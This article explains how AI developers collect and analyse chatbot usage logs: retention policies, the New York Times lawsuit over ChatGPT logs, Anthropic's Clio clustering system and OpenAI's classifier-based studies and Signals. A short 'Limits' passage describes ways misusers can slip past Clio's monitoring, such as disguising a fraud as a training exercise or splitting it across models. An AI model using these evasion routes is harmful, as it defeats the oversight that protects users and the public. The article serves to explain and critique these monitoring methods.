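# How AI developers learn from real use: usage analytics, privacy protection and their blind spots

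## What developers record when people use their models

Companies that offer AI models over the internet keep records of how people use them. A record may include the text of a conversation, the time and account, a rating from the user, or a warning from an automatic safety check. These records are called usage data, and automatically collecting and analyzing such data from a released product is called telemetry. Developers study usage data to learn what people want from a model, how some people abuse it, and where it fails. Some publish part of what they find.

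OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued for the practice on safety grounds in an April 2023 post titled *Our approach to AI safety*. It reasoned that testing before release cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, so "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making later systems safer. This reasoning leads to iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that experience with each release informs the next. For this to work, use has to produce evidence of a problem, and the developer has to notice that evidence among everything else in the logs, understand the cause and act before the harm spreads.

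Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes much the same argument in *Clio* (2024). Evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) depend on people knowing in advance what to look for, while real conversations can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. When the company launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, it screened actual use for harms its tests might have missed.

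### From a request to a log

Suppose a woman in Ohio opens ChatGPT on her phone, attaches her CV and asks for a cover letter. The app sends her message and CV to OpenAI's servers, the model replies, and OpenAI stores the exchange under her account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects what her phone sends automatically: the IP address, which shows roughly where she is, the type of device and browser, and the date and time. It already has her name, contact details and date of birth from when she signed up, and her payment details if she subscribes. If she rates the reply, OpenAI records that too. Developers also run automatic safety checks on conversations and log the resulting flags and scores.

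Google collects similar data for its Gemini assistant, and the log has grown now that assistants carry out tasks. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it includes the model's intermediate thinking steps, crash reports, data from other apps the user has linked, the address and content of web pages, and sometimes the contents of the screen.

The log's metadata, such as the time and the account, is enough to count users or track how often they return, without anyone reading the text. A developer can learn from a bad rating that something displeased the user, but often not what it was. The text is the most informative part of the log and also the most sensitive. Deleting the name from the CV in the example would not make it anonymous, because an employer, a small town and a graduation year may together identify one person. Personal information includes such combinations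 as well as names and phone numbers.

### Five routes to a model

OpenAI holds this log because the woman used its own app. The same model, or a close relative of it, may reach people by other routes, and the log then ends up elsewhere:

- In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the developer holds the log.
- On a business plan the developer stores the log on the customer's behalf, and the customer's administrators may be able to read it and set how long it lasts.
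- Through a first-party API, the developer's own interface for requests from other software, the developer usually holds a short-lived log (30 days at OpenAI, and nothing at all under a zero-data-retention agreement), while the company that built the software may keep its own.
- Through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, any log sits in the first place with the cloud company.
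- With downloaded weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model on their own hardware, whoever runs the model holds whatever log there is.

Published findings tend to come from consumer apps rather than API traffic. For example, the million conversations in Anthropic's first large usage study all came from the Free and Pro tiers of its consumer app. The company also analysed some first-party API traffic, but only for safety investigations, and restricted the results to authorised staff.

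### How long consumer logs last

Each of the three companies lets consumers delete chats and opt out of having them used for training, though the rules differ in detail. Anthropic introduced its current rules in August 2025, when it asked every consumer user to choose whether their chats could be used to train Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The choice did not apply to business plans, the API or the cloud resellers. The retention periods below for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and those for the other two companies come from the privacy documents already named.

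| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After deletion by the user | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Private mode | Temporary Chat: up to 30 days, no longer except for safety or legal reasons | Incognito chat: no use for training | Temporary chat: 72 hours, no use for training |
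| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only while the user allows it; de-identified copies last up to 5 years | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Longer periods | Content behind a ban: no fixed limit | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; their safety scores: up to 7; feedback: 5 | Reviewed feedback and the chats around it: up to 3 years |

Anthropic may keep the safety score of a flagged chat for five years longer than the chat itself. Once the chat is deleted, nobody can check the score against it. When Gemini users with Keep Activity turned off send feedback, they also submit up to 24 hours of preceding chats, which human reviewers may read. If a user opts out of training, Anthropic stops using their chats in future training runs but does not change models it has already trained on them.

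More important for usage research, opting out of training does not remove a person's data from the statistics. Google tells users that their Gemini settings do not control whether it processes chats into anonymised data. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve the right to remove identifying details from personal data and use the result for research.

### The New York Times case

A court can override all of these periods, as one did in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other news publishers brought similar suits, and they wanted the logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their work. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but she changed her mind after the publishers submitted figures suggesting that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On 13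 May 2025 she directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The New York Times' demand that OpenAI preserve user data covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover enterprise and education customers, or API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no data from the latter to preserve. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. It stored the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

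OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI would still hold what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would continue to preserve the outputs of certain agreed accounts. So a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may still be in secure storage, while one deleted today should be gone within 30 days.

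By then the argument had moved on to which chats OpenAI would hand over. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step, as News Plaintiffs (2026) said in a later motion for sanctions. OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample and proposed instead to search it for conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order and rejected the claim that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

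Before OpenAI made its first delivery of chats in December 2025, it ran an AI redaction tool over them that made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). These 88 million logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

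OpenAI and the news publishers now disagree about what the 20 million chats can prove. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in them, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. They say that more than a million of the chats originally selected were deleted before delivery, and that OpenAI replaced these along with another 731,402 after a processing error. They argue that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, the kind likely to contain copied news text. They also accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it could not search its logs when it had already done so. OpenAI replied in a filing that the publishers are trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news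 outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the central question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was still undecided in early November. Anthropic has faced similar demands and was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in its own lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, both Wang and the Times cited this against OpenAI.

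### Why developers do not simply read the logs

Developers receive too many conversations for people to read them all. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models every week. Even if each of them sent only one message a week, that would be over 140 million messages a day. A person who read one conversation a minute for eight hours each working day would need more than 160 years to read the 20 million chats in the Times case.

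People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often in more detail than they would tell a friend, and few expect an employee to read it. Removing personal information before employees read the chats helps, but it can go too far, as it did with the 19 billion redactions. Safety staff need some protection too, because the conversations that interest them most are about abuse, violence and suicide, and reading those all day is distressing.

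Companies also have business reasons to keep logs private. A log can contain a customer's unreleased code or plans, and a competitor with access to all the logs could see which uses of a model are growing. Outside researchers therefore often rely instead on public collections, which cover only particular settings. One example is WildChat, a set of about a million chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them.

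Google still has trained reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, disconnected from users' accounts, to judge the replies and suggest better ones. But a subset reveals little about rare events, so developers use software to analyze the rest.

### Sorting and grouping by machine

The simplest tool is a classifier, a model that assigns each message or conversation to one of a set of labels, such as "coding help" or "possible fraud". A classifier for harmful content can flag a harmless conversation, which is called a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is called a false negative. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, because a CV is full of personal information. They also sometimes flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat statistics. Anthropic's systems sometimes missed harmful conversations in which a user asked Claude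 to translate the harmful text.

Even a good classifier produces mostly false positives when its target is rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

A classifier can only find categories that someone has defined. To discover uses that nobody has listed, developers convert conversations into text embeddings and group the similar ones. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as a point in space, a request for a cover letter is close to a request for help with a job application, even if the two share hardly any words, and far from a question about sourdough.

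A common method for finding groups among such points is k-means clustering. The analyst picks a number of groups, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the points, at random in the simplest version. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers, or at least never raises, the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

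$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation *i* and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its group. The procedure can settle on a grouping that is not the best one available, and a different starting position may give a different answer. The choice of *k* matters as well: with a small *k*, cover letters may share a group with every other kind of business writing, and with a large one they may split by profession. Whatever the setting, the output is a set of numbered groups without names. Someone, or another model, still has to look at the conversations in group 412 and work out what they have in common.

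## How Clio groups conversations without human readers

Anthropic's system, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), uses the company's own model, Claude, to read conversations in place of people. It takes a sample of conversations, sorts them into groups and writes a description of each group. When Clio is used for research, Anthropic's analysts see the descriptions and some counts but not the conversations. Anthropic published the method in December 2024 and renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The 2024 version ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

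An invented conversation illustrates the steps. Marta keeps bees in a small town in Vermont. One October evening she pastes two weeks of readings from her hive scale into Claude, says the hive has lost four kilograms, and asks whether to feed the bees syrup before winter. Claude asks about the weather, and after three exchanges she has a feeding plan.

### Extracting facets

A facet is a question that Clio answers about every conversation. A short program can answer some of these questions, such as how many turns the conversation had. For the rest, Clio gives Claude 3 Haiku the whole transcript and the question. The prompt for an open-ended question includes instructions to answer in English in at most two sentences, to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, and to "assume neither good nor bad faith". Clio also supplies the first words of the answer ("The user's overall request for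 the assistant is to"), so every summary has the same form.

Marta's transcript goes in, and a short record comes out:

- Request: interpret falling beehive weights and advise on feeding bees before winter
- Language: English
- Exchanges: 3
- Concern score, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning): 1

Her name, her town and the readings are gone. Later steps work from this record and not from the transcript.

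### Embedding and clustering

Clio next takes one of the text facets, here the request, and uses a public model called all-mpnet-base-v2 to convert each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. According to *Urania* (2025), a Google paper that describes a simplified copy of Clio, summarizing conversations before embedding them brings together those with similar content but different structure. For example, Marta's page of scale readings looks nothing like another beekeeper's one-line question, but their summaries may be nearly identical.

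The choice of facet determines which conversations count as similar. Clio groups Marta's conversation with those of other beekeepers if it clusters by request, but may group it with those of people who paste in tables of numbers if it clusters by prompting style.

K-means then divides the embeddings into *k* clusters. For a single cluster *C* with centre $\mu$, the total squared distance that it tries to minimize depends only on how far the members are from each other:

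$$\sum_{x \in C} \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \sum_{y \in C} \lVert x - y \rVert^2.$$

The objective is the sum of this quantity over all *k* clusters. It uses no category names, so clustering can find uses that nobody thought to look for. A classifier with a fixed list of labels would have to put Marta's conversation under "gardening" or "other", and a sudden rise in beekeeping questions would only make "other" slightly larger. K-means can give beekeeping its own cluster if enough people ask about it. In its first large study, Anthropic found clusters for dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in the word "strawberry", few of which anyone would have thought to list in advance.

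People still affect the result by writing the facet question and setting *k*, and there is rarely a single right way to group the data. Anthropic describes conversations as spread along a continuum, so k-means has to draw borders where there are no clean gaps. The company warns in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that two runs on the same data will draw those borders differently.

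Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the sample but keeps the values secret. Anyone who knew them could estimate how many conversations a coordinated campaign could run before it formed a distinct cluster. *Urania* sets *k* for its copy of Clio so that clusters average about 150 conversations, which would mean some 6,700 clusters for a million conversations.

### Naming the clusters

At this point Marta's conversation belongs to a numbered cluster without a name. Clio gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fits the first set but not the second. If the nearby summaries are about backyard chickens and garden pests, "Give advice about animals" is too broad, so the model has to write something like "Advise on beehive health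 and seasonal feeding". In research runs, Clio then discards clusters that are too small or whose descriptions contain private details.

In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) criticize this method as "lossy" because one model writes a detailed summary, the embedding reduces it to numbers, and another model has to recover the meaning from the resulting group. Their system, built at Google, doesn't use embeddings. Instead, a language model proposes topics from common keywords and then sorts the conversations into them.

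### Building the hierarchy and the map

A list of several thousand clusters is too long to browse, so Clio arranges them in levels. The names and descriptions may not all fit into Claude's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so Clio works through them in batches:

1. It embeds the name and description of every cluster and uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each.
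2. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters outside, so that topics on a border are neither counted twice nor lost.
3. Claude merges duplicate proposals from different neighbourhoods.
4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, in case their order influences the choice.
5. Claude renames each category to suit the clusters that ended up in it.

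Clio repeats this until it reaches the number of top-level categories the analyst wants. With *L* levels in total, it shrinks the number of clusters by the same factor each time:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.$$

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is $(10/1000)^{1/2} = 0.1$, so the middle level has about 100 categories. Marta's cluster might go into "Advise on keeping animals at home", which might go into "Help with household and outdoor tasks".

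The upper levels can be vague. In Anthropic's examples from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, one user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another wanted to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Their base clusters were specific, but both ended up in the top category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A Roblox player's question about ranked matches went from competitive gaming advice to the poorly fitting top category "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

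Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map. For the map, the UMAP algorithm reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to two coordinates, keeping similar conversations close together where possible. An analyst can zoom in from broad categories to small clusters and colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish. An analyst who selected the beekeeping cluster would see its languages, the length of its conversations and how these have changed over time. The map is only for exploration, and the published statistics do not depend on it.

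### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Anthropic needed conversations whose topics it already knew. Staff wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subtopics and then generate 19,476 synthetic chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the chats without seeing the topics. It then received the list of 20 and assigned each cluster to one of them. This put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

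This is good evidence that the small clusters group similar conversations and have accurate names, but weaker evidence for the broad categories, because Clio was given the correct ones to choose from. When it had to create its own, most were sensible, but it put a significant share of the geopolitics chats under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The synthetic chats were also tidier than real ones, since Claude wrote each around a single subtopic. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, and Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster.

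Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. One likely reason is that Clio writes all its summaries in English, so the embedding model never has to compare text in different languages.

Clio did worse on a second set of 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, assigning 84% of them to the correct one of 18 topics. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the chats, and partly to overlap between topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from Clio itself, but safety staff care most about these subjects.

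Checking Clio on real data did require human readers. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. They judged 97% of the cluster names accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. For example, a cluster for business case studies might include a request to analyze a stock.

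Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Extracting one facet accounts for $45 of that, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each conversation, 300 for the question and 100 for the summary. Naming 1,000 clusters adds $3.75, and building the hierarchy adds six cents. The naming estimate looks too low because it assumes a million tokens of input, while showing the model 100 summaries of 100 tokens for each cluster would take ten million and cost about $30. Even then, the run would cost less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

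### What people used Claude for in October 2024

The first published findings describe a million conversations that Free and Pro users had with Claude between 17 and 24 October 2024. The ten largest categories, with the shares Anthropic reported, were:

| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile app development | 10.4% |
| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
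| Education and career development | 7.1% |
| Advanced AI and machine learning applications | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Language translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps (running and updating software) and cloud infrastructure | 3.9% |
| Digital marketing and search engine optimization | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualization | 3.5% |

App development, AI applications and DevOps together made up a fifth of all conversations. The ten categories covered 61%, and the rest was spread over many smaller uses, such as planning traffic flow and having Claude run a fantasy role-playing game.

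Anthropic also ran Clio on two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding was common in both, but WildChat contained a great many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes largely from a website where people compare chatbots, had more attempts to test what the models could and would do. A researcher with only the public data would have formed a different idea of what people want from a chatbot.

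To compare languages, Anthropic used a larger sample of about 2.3 million conversations from 24 October to 13 November. It divided each language's share of a cluster by the language's share of the whole sample. For Chinese, this ratio was 4.4 in a cluster about writing crime and mystery fiction. Elder care and ageing populations came up more than usual in Japanese and Chinese conversations. Conversations in languages other than English were more likely to be about economic theory or about anime and manga.

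A topic with a high ratio isn't necessarily common, since most Japanese conversations may still be about code. Anthropic notes that several clusters can describe the same activity, so there may have been another crime fiction cluster with fewer Chinese speakers. This sample also gave more weight to long conversations, unlike the sample used for the table.

### Research runs and safety runs

All these findings come from research runs, which exclude business plans, API traffic and customers with zero data retention. Analysts can see a cluster only if it passes an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of accounts and conversations. Employees cannot access the raw conversations in these runs, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. Anthropic also excluded Team, Enterprise and API data from the studies that researchers at Stanford, Oxford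 and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) designed for Clio in 2026.

Safety runs drop the thresholds that protect small groups of ordinary users, because those thresholds would also hide small groups of abusers. They also drop the automatic check for private details, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts so that Anthropic can identify which ones to ban. These runs can also include some first-party API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organizations with zero data retention. The few employees authorized to see the results can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster, so Clio helps human readers decide what to read. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster alone.

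Anthropic used this mode in the months before the US elections of November 2024. A model first classified whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. Clio then clustered those that did, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further runs, some manual reading and the removal of accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. Clio also helped the company find networks of automated accounts.

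Anthropic also uses Clio to look for mistakes in its other safety systems. It had Claude give each of 500,000 conversations a concern score, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they disagreed were more useful. In one cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations, which suggested that they were missing some. However, this comparison treated the concern scores as correct, although they are also a model's judgments. In a separate check on 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human ratings was imperfect, at 0.84, so the classifiers may have been right in some of the disputed clusters.

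### Limits

Clio is poor at finding rare events. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a single request for help with a terrible crime ends up in the nearest one, whose name describes the other conversations in it. Dropping the aggregation threshold does not solve this. Anthropic says Clio is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. People who know how the system works may also try to keep their conversations from standing out.

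The summaries can also be wrong, because the model may invent details, miss sarcasm or misread slang. The later steps don't have the transcript, so they can't use it to correct these errors. Even a perfect summary would describe only what the user wrote. Someone planning a fraud can present it as a training exercise, or split the work between Claude and another company's model so that each part looks innocent.

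Clio also has no information about what happens after a chat. It could count how many people asked about feeding bees in October, but not how many followed the advice or whether their bees survived the winter. Anthropic recommends combining Clio with user surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world effects.

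## How OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into fixed categories

OpenAI writes its categories first and then has a language model sort ChatGPT messages into them, whereas Clio derives its categories from the data. The main study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard. OpenAI has since turned it into a regular series of public statistics called OpenAI Signals.

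### From a message to a label

The team took a random sample of messages that people sent from Free, Plus and Pro accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. It labelled single messages because some people use one endless conversation for everything, and a single label for all of it would mean little. But a message such as "make it shorter" is hard to interpret alone, so the model also sees what came before. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the steps are:

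1. An internal tool, itself a language model, removes personal information from the text, and OpenAI separates the text from the user's account.
2. The classifier receives the message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, each cut to 5,000 characters.
3. The classifier (GPT-5 mini, in Signals) answers with a label from a fixed list.
4. Researchers analyze the labels without seeing the text.

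If someone pastes in a long contract and types a question underneath, the cut at 5,000 characters may remove the question.

The study used five classifiers. One labels whether a message is part of the user's work. This is debatable for the woman in Ohio who attached her CV and asked for a cover letter, since applying for a job concerns employment but nobody is paying her to do it. Another distinguishes asking (seeking information or advice), doing (having ChatGPT produce something) and expressing (neither), and her request is clearly doing. A third picks one of 24 topics, and its prompt gives a cover letter as an example of "personal writing or communication". A fourth matches the message to a work activity in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, and the fifth rates how satisfied the user seems.

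OpenAI printed most of these prompts in the data dictionary for Signals, along with the seven groups into which it combines the 24 topics:

| Published group | Topics in the group | An example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice; tutoring; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty and self-care | "How do black holes work?" |
| Writing | Editing; personal writing; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction | "Please shorten this paragraph." |
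| Seeking information | Specific facts; products; recipes | "What is regenerative agriculture?" |
| Technical help | Programming; calculation; data analysis | "Convert 150 kilometers to miles." |
| Multimedia | Creating images; analyzing images; other media | "What does this sign say?" |
| Self-expression | Chitchat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role-play | "Do you like ice cream?" |
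| Other or unknown | Questions about the model; anything else; unclear requests | "Who made you?" |

The prompts for classifying messages as work-related or not, and as asking, doing or expressing, also include a warning not to follow any instructions in the conversation. Without it, the classifier might respond to a request for a poem by writing one instead of labeling the message.

### Checking the labels against human judgment

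Because the team could not read private chats, it checked the model's labels against labels that people gave to conversations from WildChat. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares the study's title, notes that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with each other.

The usual measure of such agreement is kappa, which corrects for the matches that people would reach by chance:

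$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.46 on the topic of a conversation and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement on topics, a kappa of 0.46 means that two annotators chose the same topic about 57% of the time.

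The table above suggests one reason. A question about black holes counts as tutoring, and so as practical guidance, while a question about regenerative agriculture counts as seeking information. A sensible person could easily swap them. These kappas measure how much people agree with each other, not how accurate the model is, but where people disagree this much, there is no firm answer to test the model against. The check was also small, with 149 conversations across 24 topics, or about six per topic on average. WildChat users are also not typical ChatGPT users, since Anthropic's comparison showed that they wrote a great many prompts for an image generator.

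The score of 0.13 is too low to support any finding about user satisfaction. OpenAI did not include the satisfaction label in the first release of Signals.

Thoughtful Technologist also ran the work prompt on an invented conversation that was entirely about work except for a casual remark at the end, and the model labelled it as not work. The post concludes that a closing "thanks" can cause a whole thread to be misclassified. That overstates the problem, because OpenAI labels a randomly chosen message, which is usually not the last one. But OpenAI's prompt includes an instruction to consider the context, so "thanks" at the end of a work chat should arguably count as work. If the model often gets this wrong, the study underestimates work use.

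### Linking messages to jobs without seeing either

The team also wanted to know how use differs by occupation and education, which chat logs do not reliably show. Joining people's job records to their messages in an ordinary database would have created a very sensitive file, so the team used a data clean room, a secure environment where researchers can query combined data without seeing individual records.

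Researchers could run only queries approved in advance, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. They could, for example, request the share of work-related messages among people in one occupation. The clean room matched the message labels to the job records, calculated the share and returned it only if the group contained at least 100 users. Nobody on the team had direct access to an individual's job or education data, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*.

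The analysis showed that work use was more common among educated users in highly paid professional occupations. Many cells in the study's table of work activities by occupation are blank because too few people fell into them to meet the minimum group size. The clean room also covered only a sample of users, so its results are less certain than those for messages overall.

### What people used ChatGPT for in mid-2025

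By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly 10% of the world's adults, used ChatGPT every week. Chatterji and colleagues reported that these users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over the year, while other messages grew eightfold. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, rather than from newcomers with different interests. In *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Chatterji said he found the 27% of messages related to work surprisingly high for a consumer product.

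Practical guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Programming made up only 4.2%. In Anthropic's October 2024 sample, web and mobile app development alone made up 10.4% of Claude use, although Anthropic counted conversations rather than messages. Technical help on ChatGPT fell from nearly 12% to 5% in a year, perhaps because programmers moved to specialised coding tools that the study did not cover.

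Asking and doing made up about equal shares of messages in mid-2024. By July 2025, asking had risen to 52% of all messages and doing had declined. But doing was very common in work messages, about 35% of which were requests to produce or edit writing.

Logs can correct impressions from other sources. A Harvard Business Review article had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums, but relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT sample. Part of the gap comes from how the categories are defined. OpenAI's prompt lists "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role-play, and a worried user's request for help with a difficult email would probably count as writing. Even so, therapy and companionship could be the top use only if a very large number of such messages were counted in other categories.

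### Signals and the picture in 2026

OpenAI launched Signals in February 2026 with monthly figures from July 2024 to December 2025. Anyone can download the shares of messages by topic, age group, plan and purpose. OpenAI adds a little random noise to these shares to protect privacy. The first release used 100,000 messages a month, so chance would rarely move a share of 8% by more than 0.2 percentage points. In a subgroup of 1,000 messages, a share of 20% could easily be off by 2.5 points. OpenAI warns that figures for individual US states are less precise than global ones.

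Signals uses the same prompts as the 2025 study but samples messages differently. The study first picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. Signals picks messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose users send two messages in each of 90 conversations to look up a fact, and 42 messages in each of 10 role-playing conversations. Role-play would make up 10% of the sample under the study's method but 70% under the Signals method. Combining the two sets of figures could therefore show a trend that never happened. Signals data go back to July 2024, so using them for the whole period is safer.

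The latest release, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (2026), came out in October, with data up to September 2026. OpenAI had added country-by-country data in August. *From asking to doing* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that more than a billion people used ChatGPT by then and that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI had released a new image generator in April. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the largest categories.

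The title of that post suggests that people have moved from asking to doing. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares work messages with non-work messages rather than earlier messages with later ones, so it doesn't show that doing has become more common overall. Outside work, asking was the largest category.

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who signed up between October 2025 and May 2026 sent 50% more messages a day after six months than when they started, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is stronger evidence of deeper use, because the number of tasks is a running total that includes tasks people tried once and never repeated. Early users were disproportionately male, but by June 2026 people with typically feminine first names accounted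 for most usage among users whose names OpenAI could classify.

### Who is missing from the figures

Signals excludes people who opted out of training, although OpenAI's privacy policy would let the company include their de-identified data. These people probably care more than others about privacy, and some may have opted out because they handle confidential material. If so, the figures underestimate how often people use ChatGPT for sensitive matters, and perhaps for work.

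Signals also excludes people who say they are under 18. This removes a lot of schoolwork, so the true share of tutoring is probably higher than reported, and the true share of games and role-play may be higher too. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 still counts as an adult.

Deleted conversations are missing too. People may be more likely to delete a chat about an illness or an affair than one about a spreadsheet, which would make personal topics look rarer than they are. Deletion could also distort trends. If OpenAI takes a fresh sample of old messages for a new release, a larger share of chats may be missing from 2024 than from last month, because users have had years rather than weeks to delete them.

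OpenAI excludes banned accounts, which removes many of the people who abused ChatGPT, so Signals cannot show how common abuse is. Banning an account in 2026 may also remove its harmless messages from 2025. OpenAI excludes deactivated accounts as well. Some of these presumably belonged to people who tried ChatGPT and gave up on it, so the users who remain in the sample may be more satisfied and more active on average than all users.

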